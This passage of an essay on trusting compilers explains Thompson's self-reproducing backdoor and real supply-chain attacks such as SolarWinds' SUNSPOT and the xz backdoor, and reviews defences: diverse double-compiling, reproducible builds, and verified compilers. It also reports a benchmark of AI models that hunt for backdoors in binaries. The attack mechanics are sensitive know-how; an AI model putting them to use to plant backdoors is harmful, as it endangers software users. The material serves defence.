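Thompson's compiler follows all of these rules. Its added code examines only lines that any compiler has to read, and writes only to the binary that any compiler has to produce. The self-printing trick lets the compiler carry the text it inserts, so it doesn't need to fetch that text. A cruder version that kept the text in a hidden file would break the last rule.

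A backdoor can persist from one compiler to the next despite the ban on memory between runs, because the compiler writes the backdoor into its output and the user installs that output as the new compiler. A sandbox can't block this transfer without also blocking the new compiler.

The compiler also satisfies noninterference, since the same source code always gives the same binary. Labeling the compiler's code as tainted would rule out every output, clean or not, as with the sorting routine. Wheeler observes that tools for detecting intrusions or changed files can't easily deal with a corrupted compiler, because it accepts source code and generates an executable just as an uncorrupted one does, and a compiler is supposed to produce new code.

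Running the compiled login program in a sandbox, as one might run a game from an untrusted compiler, wouldn't help the group. The backdoor changes only whether login lets someone in, which is the decision the program exists to make. The sandbox has to let login accept people who type the right password, and it can't check the password without doing login's job itself. Everyone with an account relies on that decision, and one wrong decision gives the attacker the whole system.

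### XcodeGhost: an altered copy of Apple's tools

Later attackers have mostly used simpler methods. Cox remarks that nobody needs Thompson's backdoor, because most people run programs without source code or never check that a binary matches its source. Self-reproduction is useful only against victims who rebuild their compiler from clean source, since those who install a ready-made compiler will use whatever binary the attacker gives them.

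In September 2015, Chinese developers discovered altered copies of Xcode, Apple's tools for writing iPhone and Mac apps. Palo Alto Networks' *Novel Malware XcodeGhost Modifies Xcode, Infects Apple iOS Apps* traces how they spread. The official installer was nearly 3 gigabytes and could download very slowly from Apple's servers in China, so some developers got it elsewhere. About six months before the discovery, somebody had posted links on several developer forums to copies on a Chinese file-sharing service. Palo Alto Networks found that all the copies of versions 6.1 to 6.4 were infected.

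Palo Alto Networks' *More Details on the XcodeGhost Malware and Affected iOS Apps* (2015) explains how the malware got into apps. The attackers had added a file of compiled code with the same name as one of Apple's standard components. They also changed a settings file so that the linker, the tool that joins the compiled parts of a program, always included that file. Each app then sent details such as its own name, the phone's name and type, and the user's country to the attackers' servers, and the attackers could send back commands, for example to display a message.

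Apple's reviewers accepted infected apps into the App Store, which Palo Alto Networks attributes to the added code's mild behavior. Palo Alto Networks counted at least 39 infected apps, including the messaging app WeChat. Another security team claimed 3,418, a figure Palo Alto Networks had not verified. Apple removed apps and told developers to rebuild them with an official copy of Xcode. Rebuilding worked because the official copy was clean and XcodeGhost could not copy itself into it.

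A build sandbox would not have protected the developers, who trusted the linker's output. The linker read files from its own installation and wrote an app, as the linker in an official copy does. Blocking network access during the build would not have helped either, because the added code contacted the attackers only when somebody ran the app. On the phone, that code ran as part of the app, with the same access as the app's real code.

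Developers could have detected the altered copies of Xcode by checking Apple's digital signature. When Palo Alto Networks did this, the check revealed the extra files. A signature check only detects tampering that happens after Apple signs Xcode, so it doesn't protect developers against Apple itself. Developers could also have found the extra linker setting in their build logs, if they had known to look for it.

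Palo Alto Networks warned that malware already on a developer's Mac could have put the extra file into a genuine copy of Xcode without special permission, so attackers didn't need to offer a fake download. A sandbox that stopped the malware from changing Xcode's folder could have prevented this. It would not have protected a developer who installed a copy of Xcode that already contained the file.

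### SolarWinds: a source file swapped during the build

In the SolarWinds attack, which became public in December 2020, the tampering came from outside the build tools. SolarWinds sells Orion, a product that organizations use to manage their computer networks. According to The Hacker News' *SUNSPOT Malware* (2021), the attackers entered the company's network on 4 September 2019. They later added a backdoor to official Orion updates by means of a program that investigators named SUNSPOT. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a report by a security company that helped with the investigation, reconstructs what it did on a build server:

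1. SUNSPOT started whenever the server started, and checked once a second for MsBuild.exe, the Microsoft tool that runs the build.
2. When it found one, it read that program's memory to see whether it was building Orion.
3. If so, it replaced one source file, InventoryManager.cs, with a version that contained the backdoor, before the compiler could read it.
4. When the build finished, it put the original file back.

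The attackers tried to avoid build errors, which SolarWinds' developers would have investigated. SUNSPOT replaced the file only if its contents matched the version the attackers expected, and the inserted code turned off compiler warnings about itself. A developer who looked at the source folder after the build would have found the original file. SecurityWeek reports that the attackers appear to have used the backdoor to send further malware to only the few hundred customers that interested them enough.

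Customers trusted the output of SolarWinds' build server. CrowdStrike's account describes no change to the compiler, which compiled the source file SUNSPOT had substituted as it would any other. SUNSPOT didn't need to reproduce itself as Thompson's backdoor did, because it stayed on the server and altered each new build.

Confining only the compiler would not have stopped SUNSPOT, because the compiler wasn't the malicious program. A sandbox around the whole build would have worked, provided it kept other programs from reading the build tool's memory and changing its source files. In the proof by Sammler and colleagues, this kind of isolation protects trusted code from untrusted code running next to it.

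But the sandbox would have to be out of the attackers' control. SUNSPOT gave itself the right to inspect other programs' memory, which Windows normally reserves for administrators. Someone with administrator rights can often disable a sandbox on the same machine, so SolarWinds would probably have needed to build Orion on a separate machine that the attackers couldn't reach.

Even that would have protected only against tampering from outside. If the attackers had put a malicious compiler on the separate machine, it could have inserted the same backdoor while translating the original InventoryManager.cs, without inspecting another program or changing a source file. Rebuilding Orion with a clean compiler on a clean machine could have revealed either attack, if the same source code reliably gave the same binary.

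### Attacks that arrive with the source code

The attack on xz, a widely used set of data compression tools, came through the project's own releases. Andres Freund, a software developer, noticed that logins over ssh, the standard program for remote access to Linux machines, had become slow. A failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. Freund (2024) reported in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* that he had traced the delay to liblzma, xz's compression library, and found a backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. He thought the person who had published the changes was probably directly involved.

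The xz attack changed the build without changing the compiler. One line in the release archives, missing from the project's public source repository, ran a hidden script while the computer was preparing to compile xz. The script altered the build instructions to add a file of compiled malicious code. Cox's *The xz attack shell script* (2024) explains that the attacker disguised this file as test data because it would otherwise have looked suspicious in the repository. The script also checked that it was running on the right kind of Linux system and as part of a Debian or RPM package build. Many Linux distributions deliver software in these two formats.

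Linux distributions trusted the output of xz's build scripts. The attack did not need to reproduce itself, since every copy of the release contained it. A build sandbox would not have stopped it, because everything the script needed was in the release archive and the library it modified was the one the build was supposed to produce.

Confining the finished library would have been more useful. On the affected systems, the ssh server loaded liblzma indirectly, and the malicious code then redirected a function that the server uses to check login keys. A sandbox around liblzma, like those that Firefox puts around some of its libraries, would have blocked this, because a compression library doesn't need to change another library's functions. A sandbox around the login program would not have stopped Thompson's backdoor, which misused the decision that login has to make about whether to let a user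 in.

Several attacks in 2025 and 2026 also targeted builds. On 20 August 2026, an attacker who had taken over a maintainer's account published malicious updates to three packages for the programming language Rust. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hackers Tied to Rust Supply Chain Attack* reports that the malware attacked developers' computers and automated build systems before the compiler had finished. Cyber Security News' *Popular Rust Packages With 244M Downloads Compromised to Run Malware* adds that a package involved in the attack, named proc-macro1 to resemble the popular proc-macro2, downloaded and ran a file during the build. The attack exploited developers' trust in the packages rather than a compromised compiler, and neither report describes a backdoor that reproduced itself through the compiler. A build sandbox without network access would have blocked the download.

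Doctor Web's *Software developers are the target* describes a Windows trojan, first seen in late 2025, that combines both kinds of attack. On a developer's computer, it looks for files that other programs depend on and adds malicious code to them. It targets winnetwk.h, a header file in Microsoft's toolkit for Windows programs, and a source file of Dear ImGui, a popular library for building user interfaces. The developer's compiler then includes the malicious code in every program that uses either file. The trojan also changes project files so that opening or building a project runs a command that downloads more malware.

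This trojan reproduces without a compiler that compiles itself. Infected programs carry it to other computers, and if another developer runs one, the trojan can alter that developer's files. A sandbox could keep the trojan away from the toolkit and the source files, and a build without network access would block the downloads. But if a developer has already copied the altered Dear ImGui file into a project, a sandboxed build server will compile the malicious code into the finished program without breaking any of the sandbox's rules.

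## Checking a compiler with a second compiler

Rebuilding a compiler with itself can't show whether it contains Thompson's backdoor, because the clean and backdoored versions both reproduce themselves. A check that uses a second, unrelated compiler can detect the backdoor. Henry Spencer suggested such a check in a short online posting in 1998. Wheeler worked it out in detail, named it diverse double-compiling, proved that it works under stated assumptions, and gave the first public demonstrations.

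### Two compilations and a comparison

Suppose the group at Bell Labs suspects its C compiler, a binary we can call A. It has the clean source code s and a second C compiler, T, from somebody who had nothing to do with the first. As before, c(s) is the binary that compiler c produces from s. The group then does three things:

1. It compiles s with T, which gives a new compiler X = T(s).
2. It compiles s again, this time with X, which gives Y = X(s).
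3. It compares Y with A, byte for byte.

X is a working C compiler, because s is the source code of one. Its machine code probably looks nothing like A's, since T translates C in its own way. But X does what s tells it to do, and so does the clean binary G. Given the same input, they therefore produce the same output:

Y = X(s) = G(s) = G.

A is identical to Y if it is clean, but not if it is the backdoored binary E. In Cox's reconstruction, E and Y differ even in length.

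Two different compilers almost never produce identical binaries, and the method doesn't require them to, though many people think it does. Wheeler illustrates this with a C program that prints 2 + 2. Two compilers will translate it into different machine code, but both versions print 4. When the program is itself a compiler, its output is a binary, so the method checks whether both versions produce the same binary.

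Some compilers were built by an older version or a different compiler rather than by themselves. The first step then uses the source code p of this "parent" compiler, so X = T(p) and Y = X(s). Wheeler also recommends a trial run in which the tester repeats the process that supposedly produced A and checks that the result is A. A backdoored compiler can pass this trial, but a failure shows that the tester doesn't yet have all the right files and settings.

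If the group skipped the comparison and used Y from then on, it would depend entirely on T, as it previously depended on A. With the comparison, an attacker has to corrupt both compilers. An outsider can also run the check on a binary that thousands of people have already installed, and publish the result.

### What the proof assumes

A match shows that A corresponds to s, meaning that A does what s specifies and nothing else. For a compiler that builds itself, the argument is as follows. T translates s accurately, so X behaves as s specifies. A compiler that behaves as s specifies translates s accurately, so Y corresponds to s. A is identical to Y, so A corresponds to s.

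The comparison uses only one input, the compiler's own source, but its conclusion covers every program that A will ever compile. This is possible because the output is a complete program, and once the group knows all of A's bytes, it knows how A will behave on any input. Testing the sorting routine on one list would not show how it handles other lists, because its output is only a list.

The argument has these premises:

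- T handles everything in the C language that s uses, including any nonstandard extensions, and has no bug that affects this one compilation.
- T has no backdoor that s triggers.
- The compiler that s describes can itself translate s accurately.
- The tester has the right source code and the binary that people actually run, and the computers and the comparison program don't interfere.

The check can work even if T is slow, full of bugs, or malicious towards other programs. But if T contains Thompson's backdoor for this compiler, X behaves like E, the second compilation produces E, and the check wrongly passes. If T contained a different backdoor for the same compiler, Y would not match A, alerting the group. An attacker therefore has to put the same backdoor into T without knowing which compiler the group will choose. To make this harder, the group can choose T after the attack, repeat the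 check with several compilers, or write a small compiler and keep it secret.

Determinism is a premise only of a second proof, which shows that an honestly built A will always match. That proof requires the compiler that s describes to give the same output every time it compiles s, and not to rely on anything the language leaves open. If it uses random numbers or writes the time into its output, an honestly built binary may fail to match. So a lack of determinism can cause a false alarm but not a false pass. T doesn't need to be deterministic. A mismatch shows only that at least one assumption is wrong, and finding out which one can take a long time.

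Wheeler had a theorem prover find the proofs and a separate program check them.

### What happened when Wheeler tried it

The first demonstration used tcc, a small C compiler, with the widely used compiler GCC as T. Y didn't match, and after much work Wheeler found two causes, neither of them malicious. One was a bug in tcc's handling of certain small numbers. When tcc compiled itself, this bug made the new binary use a longer form of some instructions than necessary. The other was that tcc stored a 10-byte type of number in 12 bytes without setting the last two, so they contained whatever was already in memory. After he worked around both problems, the binaries matched exactly.

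Wheeler's second demonstration used two small Lisp compilers by a researcher named Goerigk, one correct and one deliberately subverted. Both correctly compiled a factorial program and reproduced themselves from the correct source code, but their output differed for a particular login program. Wheeler used an existing Lisp system, clisp, as T. The result matched the correct compiler's binary but not the subverted one's. A listing of the differences showed code that compared the input with the login program, which a correct compiler has no reason to do.

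The third tested the method at scale. Wheeler checked the C compiler of GCC 3.0.4 with Intel's icc 11.0, after finding that icc couldn't easily compile three newer versions of GCC. This check also failed at first. GCC's build instructions were supposed to recompile everything in each round, but they copied one library from the round before, so the finished compiler contained code produced by two different compilers. He corrected the instructions, built both versions again, and got identical files.

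Wheeler had hoped to check the GCC binary that came with the Linux distribution Fedora, but Fedora hadn't recorded enough about how it was built, so he made a new GCC binary instead. The GCC test therefore shows that the method works on a large compiler, but it didn't check a compiler that other people were using. The evidence that the method catches an attack comes from one small compiler that Wheeler already knew was subverted. I would put more weight on the proof than on that single case, though the other two demonstrations show how sensitive the comparison is, since two stray bytes were enough to make it fail.

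### The compiler's source code as its specification

None of these checks required anyone to write a formal specification, because the compiler's source code takes its place. The source determines what the compiler does with every program it receives, so a binary that corresponds to the source can't do anything else. But the user can trust that behavior only if the source contains no backdoors or serious bugs, and somebody has to read it to find out.

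Suppose Thompson had left his 99 lines in the compiler's source code. T would compile them, X would be a backdoored compiler, and Y would match the backdoored A exactly. The match would be correct, since the binary corresponds to its source. Likewise, a compiler that handles C incorrectly will pass if the mistake is in its source. Proofs of semantic preservation, unlike diverse double-compiling, are meant to address such mistakes.

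Source code is much easier to read than machine code, but readers can still miss malicious code in it. Contests such as the Underhanded C Contest reward programmers for malicious code that looks innocent, and in 2003 someone tried to insert such code into the Linux kernel. Wheeler suggests simple defences against the most common tricks, such as automatically reformatting the source before anyone reads it, which removes misleading indentation.

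An attacker can also put the backdoor into the source code of one version and remove it from the next, which Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack. Suppose the source of a compiler's version 2 contains a self-reproducing backdoor, and the developers use version 2 to build version 3, whose source is clean. Version 3's binary may still be backdoored, and a reviewer who reads only the source of versions 1 and 3 will miss the cause. If version 3 is supposed to have been built by version 2, the tester needs to use version 2's source as p and review it too, because T will reproduce any backdoor it contains.

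### Reproducible builds

A build is reproducible if anyone who repeats it with the same source code, tools and settings gets exactly the same binary. Diverse double-compiling depends on reproducible builds, which are also useful on their own against tampering like the swapped source file at SolarWinds.

Making builds reproducible mostly means removing small, accidental differences between them. *David A. Wheeler’s Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* lists embedded dates and times as a major cause of these differences, and items produced in no fixed order as another common one. For example, the developers of the Lisp compiler SBCL had to sort the results of set operations because different Lisp systems returned the elements in different orders. Debian, a large Linux distribution, aims to make every build of every package reproducible. The Yocto project,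 which makes tools for building Linux systems, automatically checks that its builds are reproducible.

Where exact reproduction is too much work, Wheeler proposes a weaker test that ignores differences unlikely to matter, such as dates or an extra .gitignore file, which normally lists files for a version-control tool to skip. He notes that this test could fail if a program ran the contents of .gitignore as code. He accepts that risk when the source code isn't malicious, because a well-meaning programmer would have no reason to write such a program. The weaker test is therefore meant to catch an attacker who tampered with the build, and doesn't cover one who also wrote the source.

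Reproducible builds alone don't detect Thompson's backdoor. If everyone rebuilds login with the same backdoored compiler, everyone gets the same backdoored login, so matching builds don't show that login is clean. To detect the backdoor, at least one rebuild has to start from a different compiler.

Developers did roughly this with GNU Mes, a small C compiler and Scheme interpreter. They rebuilt its C compiler on three Linux distributions (Guix, Nix and Debian) with three major versions of GCC, and later with tcc. Every attempt produced the same bytes. Wheeler welcomes this as the first public use of his method on a real binary by someone else, but says it adds only limited confidence. Three of the checks used GCC, and the distributions share many other components. A backdoor old enough could be in all three versions of GCC.

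### Building from a small seed

Projects for bootstrappable builds deal with a suspect compiler in another way, by trying to shrink the seed, which is the set of binaries a person must already have to build everything else from source. They can't eliminate the seed, but a person can check it by hand if it is small enough.

The stage0 project and builder-hex0, a minimal operating-system kernel for building compilers without trusting a ready-made binary, both work this way. They start with Hex0, a program that turns typed hexadecimal digits into bytes. Such a program needs only a few hundred bytes, so a person can check each instruction against the processor's manual. They can then use it to build slightly more capable tools, then a fuller kernel, and eventually a C compiler. Mes comes later in a similar chain for Guix, where it has helped halve the size of the seed more than once.

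Every program in the chain is built from readable source code, so the method replaces trust in a large binary with the work of reading a lot of source. It also works well with diverse double-compiling, which can check any binaries that remain in the seed.

Go's compiler is written in Go, and its developers keep a chain of this kind open by requiring that each release be buildable with an earlier one. The chain goes back to Go 1.4, the last version whose compiler was written in C. Anyone who distrusts the current Go binary can compile version 1.4 with a C compiler of their choice and work forward in stages. This helps because there are many C compilers and few independent Go compilers. The source code of the intermediate versions still matters, because a pop-up attack in any of them could carry through to the final binary.

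The hardware that runs all of this could be subverted too. Wheeler thinks that diverse double-compiling could be applied to chips in principle, but comparing two chips is far harder than comparing two files, and manufacturers often keep the details of a chip's layout secret even from its designers. A tester can treat the other software involved, such as the assembler and the operating system, as part of the compiler and check it in the same way, though this requires more source code and more reading.

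### Looking for backdoors in the binary itself

These methods need source code, which the users of many programs don't have. The alternative is to examine the binary directly. Wheeler (2010) argues in *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* that comparing a compiler's binary with its source by hand is impractical, because compilers are large and complicated and change often. AI agents might make inspection easier.

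*We hid backdoors in ~40 MB binaries* (Grabowski, Strzaliński and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that tests this, called BinaryAudit. The researchers added backdoors by hand to open-source network programs, including a web server and a program for remote logins, and compiled them. The agents received the binaries without source code, along with free tools that translate machine code into something closer to C. In most tasks, an agent had to give the address of the function containing the backdoor. The backdoors weren't well hidden, and the researchers thought a skilled person could find them fairly easily.

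Claude Opus 4.6, the best model in their first results, succeeded 49 percent of the time. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, took five minutes to find a backdoor in the web server lighttpd that ran commands sent by an attacker. It detected that one library could start other programs and traced this to the function li_check_debug_header. The function's name was still in the library, which was a useful hint that a careful attacker would have removed.

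Opus 4.6 failed on a cruder backdoor in dnsmasq, a program that assigns network addresses. It found the right function and the shell command it ran, but treated this as probably a normal feature of dnsmasq. It never traced the command to its source, a message sent over the network.

False alarms were as serious a problem as missed backdoors. Across the models, 28 percent of the checks on clean binaries produced a false alarm. A later ranking of 26 models, Quesma's *Can AI find backdoors in raw machine code?*, gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a detection rate of 49 percent and a false-alarm rate of 17 percent. If it checked 100,000 binaries, of which 100 had backdoors, it would find 49 of them and raise about 17,000 false alarms, so only one alarm in roughly 350 would be real. Grabowski and colleagues want a false-alarm rate below 0.001 percent, which would mean at most about one false alarm among those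 100,000 binaries.

GPT-5.2-Codex, at its highest reasoning setting, did better on false alarms, raising none with a detection rate of 46 percent. But the benchmark has only 33 tasks in total, too few to show that a false-alarm rate is anywhere near 0.001 percent. Detection rates have risen quickly, from 21 percent for a model released in March 2025 to 49 percent for one released in February 2026, and newer models may well do better. But attackers would hide their backdoors more carefully than the researchers did.

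A backdoor like Thompson's would probably be harder to recognize than the ones in the benchmark. Code that runs commands from the network is suspicious in almost any program, but a compiler is supposed to examine source code and write instructions into other programs. An agent might be more useful after diverse double-compiling has found a mismatch. Wheeler spent a long time tracing such differences through GCC's machine code, and an agent with both binaries could start where they differ.

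## Compilers with a proof of correctness

Diverse double-compiling does not detect mistakes in a compiler's source code. To rule out such mistakes, someone has to define a correct translation and prove that the compiler always produces one. The best-known compiler with such a proof is CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and his colleagues developed at INRIA, a French research institute.

For these compilers, a correct translation is one that preserves semantics, which means that the compiled code behaves only as its source program allows. This definition comes close to a full functional specification of a compiler. It can be short because each source program already describes what its compiled code may do.

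### CompCert's theorem

Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, begins with a program's observable behavior. This consists of its inputs and outputs and whether it ends, runs forever, or "goes wrong" by executing an operation that the language leaves undefined. Write S ⇓ B if program S can run with behavior B, and let C be the compiled version of S. The obvious requirement is that both have the same behaviors:

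for every B, S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B.

This is too strict. The C language often doesn't fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so a source program may have several permitted behaviors, and the compiler has to choose one. Compilers also delete calculations whose results nobody uses. If such a calculation would have gone wrong, the compiled program no longer does. CompCert's requirement therefore runs in one direction only, and covers only safe source programs, meaning those that never go wrong:

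if S is safe, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

CompCert comes with a proof that, if it compiles a source program without reporting an error, the compiled program does only what the source program could have done.

Leroy proves this in two parts. The first follows the source program step by step and shows that C can do whatever S does, as long as S doesn't go wrong. That alone would allow C to have other behaviors, which could include a backdoor. The second part rules this out by showing that the assembly language is deterministic. Once the inputs are fixed, C has exactly one behavior, which the first part showed is a behavior of S.

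The theorem requires a formal semantics (a mathematical definition of what each program does) for both C and assembly language, because S ⇓ B and C ⇓ B need exact meanings. The official definition of C is in English, so CompCert's developers had to write a mathematical one. If their definition differs from what programmers mean by C, or their model of the processor differs from the real one, the compiled program can be wrong even if the proof is correct.

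Leroy also considers weaker requirements. One is that if S never goes wrong, C doesn't either. This is a narrow security property, much like the containment that vWasm guarantees. Another is that C must satisfy whatever specification S satisfies. If the specification is "print a prime number" and S prints 7, C may print 11. That might be acceptable, depending on the application, but somebody would have to redo the proof whenever the specification changed. Semantic preservation implies both requirements.

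### Following one function through

Suppose a payroll program contains this function, in which an earlier version has left an unused calculation:

```
int bonus_due(int profit, int staff) {
    int each = profit / staff;
    return profit > 1000;
}
```

The program reads two numbers, calls the function and prints the result. For a profit of 5,000 and a staff of 4, the source program's only behavior is to print 1 and stop. When translating it to assembly, the compiler may delete the division, keep the two numbers in processor registers instead of memory, and turn the comparison into a few machine instructions. CompCert's back end works through six intermediate languages, and each step has its own proof. If every step preserves the program's behavior, so does the whole chain, and the compiled program also prints 1 and stops.

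A malicious compiler might make the function return 1 whenever the profit is 77. The compiled program would then print 1 where the source program can only print 0, so no compiler that satisfies the theorem can do this. The same proof covers a trigger that is twenty digits long or depends on the program's name.

Now suppose the staff is 0. Division by zero is undefined in C, so the source program goes wrong and the theorem guarantees nothing. An honest compiler that deleted the division would probably produce a program that prints 1. But a malicious compiler could produce one that erases the company's files whenever somebody enters a zero, and still satisfy the theorem. The user therefore has to show separately that the source program is safe, with a proof or an analysis tool.

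Non-malicious compilers also exploit undefined behavior. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, describe an example from the developers of Google's Native Client, a sandbox for machine code. After a routine cleanup, the source code contained an expression that shifted 1 by 32 places on a 32-bit machine, which is undefined in C. The compiler was therefore allowed to assume any result, and it turned one of the sandbox's safety checks into an instruction that did nothing.

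Some harm is possible even when the source program is safe. A programmer may overwrite a secret key with zeros after using it, so that nobody can find it in memory later. A compiler may delete this step because the program never reads the zeros. The key then stays in memory, but the theorem does not compare leftover memory contents. *Silent Bugs Matter*, a study of 4,827 potential bug reports for the compilers GCC and Clang, covers security bugs that come from correct compiler behavior, and notes that compiler developers and users can disagree about who is at fault. Semantic preservation is a full functional specification for the payroll program, but if a program handles secret keys, a malicious compiler's author could still choose a permitted translation that leaks them.

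Leroy's group had spent four years on CompCert by the time he published the proof of its back end. The group found that many translations that textbooks treat as obvious were surprisingly hard to prove correct.

### Testing compilers with random programs

Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah provided the best evidence that the proof makes a practical difference. They spent three years testing C compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Each test program does some calculations and prints a checksum, a number that summarizes the final values of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one compiler's version printed a different checksum from the others, that compiler probably had a bug.

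This works only if each test program has exactly one correct answer. The 1999 standard for C lists 191 kinds of undefined behavior and 52 kinds of unspecified behavior, where the compiler may choose between several options. Csmith has to avoid or neutralize all of them. It analyzes each piece of code while writing it, discards the piece if it might be unsafe, and wraps arithmetic in functions that prevent overflow.

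The researchers reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the system on which Clang is built. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 the highest priority. Every compiler crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. For example, one version of GCC mistranslated a function that tests whether 1 is greater than 255, so the function returned true. Turning off optimization, a common precaution, did not remove all the bugs.

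The researchers found six bugs in CompCert that caused wrong translations, all in the front end, which had no proof at the time. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to cover more of the front end. Two other bugs produced an instruction with a number too large for its field, because the formal model of the processor left out the limit, but the assembler rejected the instruction. The researchers also found a handful of crashes. They found no errors in the middle stages, where most of the bugs in other compilers were, and after about six years of processor time they could not make the version then under development produce wrong code.

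Csmith did not generate floating-point numbers, text strings, recursion or dynamic memory, so the result provides little evidence about how CompCert handles those. It is also weak evidence that a compiler isn't malicious. A random program is very unlikely to contain the login code that Thompson's compiler looked for, so a backdoored compiler could pass Csmith's tests for years. The proof rules out such backdoors in the parts it covers, and the tests are useful mainly for finding mistakes in the proof's assumptions and in the parts without a proof.

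Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong answer to a test program. The second compiler used in diverse double-compiling is therefore unlikely to share the first one's bugs by accident.

### What CompCert's users still have to trust

*The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) examines everything outside the proof that could make CompCert produce wrong code. It also covers two variants with extra features, one of them for the KVX processor. None of the bugs it lists were in the proved parts.

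| Trusted part | What can go wrong, with examples |
|---|---|
| Front end, which turns the text of a program into CompCert's formal version of C | Parts of it have no proof. A mistake about variable names made one array three bytes long instead of four. |
| Formal semantics of C | It can differ from what programmers or other compilers mean by C. |
| Coq, the proof assistant | Its developers have found about one critical bug a year, none known to have affected CompCert. |
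| Conversion of the proved code to the language OCaml, and OCaml's own compiler | Either could change the program after the proof. |
| Final steps that write out assembly code | Most of the bugs were here. One made copied blocks of memory wrong on four kinds of processor. |
| Assembler and linker | CompCert uses those of another toolchain, such as GCC's. |
| Models of the processor and of how separately compiled code fits together | They can be wrong, and the hardware itself can have faults. |

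The KVX variant had an error in its model of the processor. The KVX has an instruction that reads memory and returns 0 if the address is invalid. In the model, it returned 0 for any address outside the program's own data, but the real processor returns 0 only for addresses outside a much larger region. Code that relied on getting 0 just past the end of an array could have received some other value, and every proof would still have succeeded. The developers corrected the model.

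Monniaux and Boulmé assume that CompCert's designers would not deliberately exploit a bug in Coq, and consider it very unlikely that they would do so by accident. This is reasonable for CompCert, but not for a compiler from an untrusted author, who could search Coq's list of known bugs for one that lets him prove a false theorem. One past bug, which affected data types with more than 255 cases, allowed people to prove that false is true. A suspicious user would need an up-to-date proof checker and preferably a second, independent one. They would also have to read the formal semantics and the code that the proof doesn't cover, since a backdoor in the code that writes out the assembly would not contradict the theorem.

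*Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a control system for nuclear plants whose developers use CompCert with some of these limits in mind. A code generator produces C, and CompCert compiles it for an ARM processor. Coq (now Rocq) rechecks the proof each time the developers build CompCert from source, and they do not use the compiler's unproved extensions. The assembler, the linker and the models remain in the trusted computing base.

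### CakeML compiles itself inside a theorem prover

CompCert's proof doesn't protect it from Thompson's attack. The proof is about a program written in Coq, but users run a binary that an OCaml compiler produced. If that compiler recognized CompCert and inserted a backdoor, the theorems would still hold for the Coq program but not for the binary.

CakeML, a compiler for a version of the programming language ML, avoids this step. In *CakeML*, Kumar, Myreen and colleagues describe the first implementation, which accepts one command at a time and prints the result. They prove that its machine code prints only results that the semantics of the language permits.

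The CakeML project obtained verified machine code by having its compiler compile itself inside HOL, a theorem prover. The compiler is also a mathematical function in HOL's logic, so the prover can deduce what this function returns when its input is the compiler's own source code. The result is a binary and a theorem that the binary implements the compiler.

Thompson's backdoor survived because an installed compiler binary compiled the next one. The prover calculates CakeML's new binary from a function defined in logic, so no older CakeML binary could pass on a backdoor. The proof also covers the compiler's source code, so it rules out a backdoor written openly there, which diverse double-compiling would miss.

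The prover is still a binary that some other compiler built. An attacker could corrupt that compiler so that the prover accepts a false theorem or alters the CakeML binary while saving it to disk. The user could rerun the deduction on a prover built with a different compiler and compare the two CakeML binaries, much as in diverse double-compiling.

### Checking each translation: seL4

Translation validation means checking each translation a compiler produces, as the purchasing office checked its sorted lists, instead of proving the compiler correct. *Translation Validation for seL4* (2013), from the Australian research centre NICTA, credits Amir Pnueli and colleagues with introducing it in 1998.

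A validator takes source code and compiled code, and returns "true" only if it can establish that the compiled code preserves the source's behavior. Leroy shows that an unproved compiler combined with a proved validator gives the same guarantee as a proved compiler. If the validator doesn't accept the translation, the user gets an error message or, where the step was only an optimization, the unoptimized code. Whether a translation is correct is undecidable in general, so a validator that rejects every incorrect translation must also reject some correct ones. CompCert also uses unproved code to guide some choices, notably how to assign variables to processor registers, and can check the results afterwards.

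seL4 is a small operating-system kernel with about 10,000 lines of C and assembly. Its developers wrote 200,000 lines of proof to show that the C code meets the kernel's specification. But the proof assumed that GCC translated the C correctly, so a backdoored GCC could have produced a kernel that violated the specification despite the proof.

In *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013) removed this assumption for most of the kernel. They compiled it with an ordinary copy of GCC and used a detailed model of the ARM processor to translate the resulting machine code into a graph of what it does. They then used SMT solvers, programs that automatically decide whether logical formulas can be true, to prove that this graph behaves as the formal semantics of the C code allows. The check covered 9,500 lines of C. It worked for all the previously verified functions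 at GCC's first optimization level, and for most of seL4 at the second.

The method doesn't depend on how the binary was produced. If GCC had inserted a backdoor into one of these functions, the machine code would do something that the C code doesn't allow, and the proof for that function would fail. Murray and Sewell (2013) conclude that nobody needs to trust the compiler any more, which is true of the functions that the check covers. Sewell and colleagues left out the kernel's assembly routines and the special memory accesses that control hardware, so the check would miss a backdoor there.

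The check also requires users to trust the SMT solvers. *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C* (2014) addresses this by working towards repeating the solvers' reasoning in the proof assistant used for seL4's other proofs. Other researchers have since built a version of the check for 64-bit RISC-V, a second family of processors.

seL4's developers could have used CompCert instead. Monniaux and Boulmé quote the kernel's lead designer, Gernot Heiser, who objected that CompCert's proof uses a different logic from seL4's, and that the two might not make the same assumptions about C. If they didn't, each proof could be correct and the combination could still have a gap. The validator uses the same semantics of C as the kernel's own proofs, so this problem doesn't arise. The disadvantage is that somebody has to run the validator again on every new binary, and it may fail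 on one that is perfectly correct.

### Backdoors that rely on someone else's compiler bug

An attacker can use a compiler to create a backdoor without writing the compiler or tampering with it. Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr (2015) demonstrated this in *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs*. In their attack, the untrusted author is an ordinary contributor to another program. He picks an existing bug in one version of a compiler and proposes a change to the program that is harmless according to the rules of C but triggers the bug.

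"Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs" describes a backdoor in sudo, a Unix program that lets approved users run commands as the system's administrator. The change to sudo's source code was disguised as an improvement to its debugging messages. The changed program let an unapproved user become administrator when compiled with Clang 3.3, but not when compiled with a later version of Clang or with GCC. A formal verification tool proved that the old and new source code were equivalent, so reading or verifying the source could not have revealed a backdoor.

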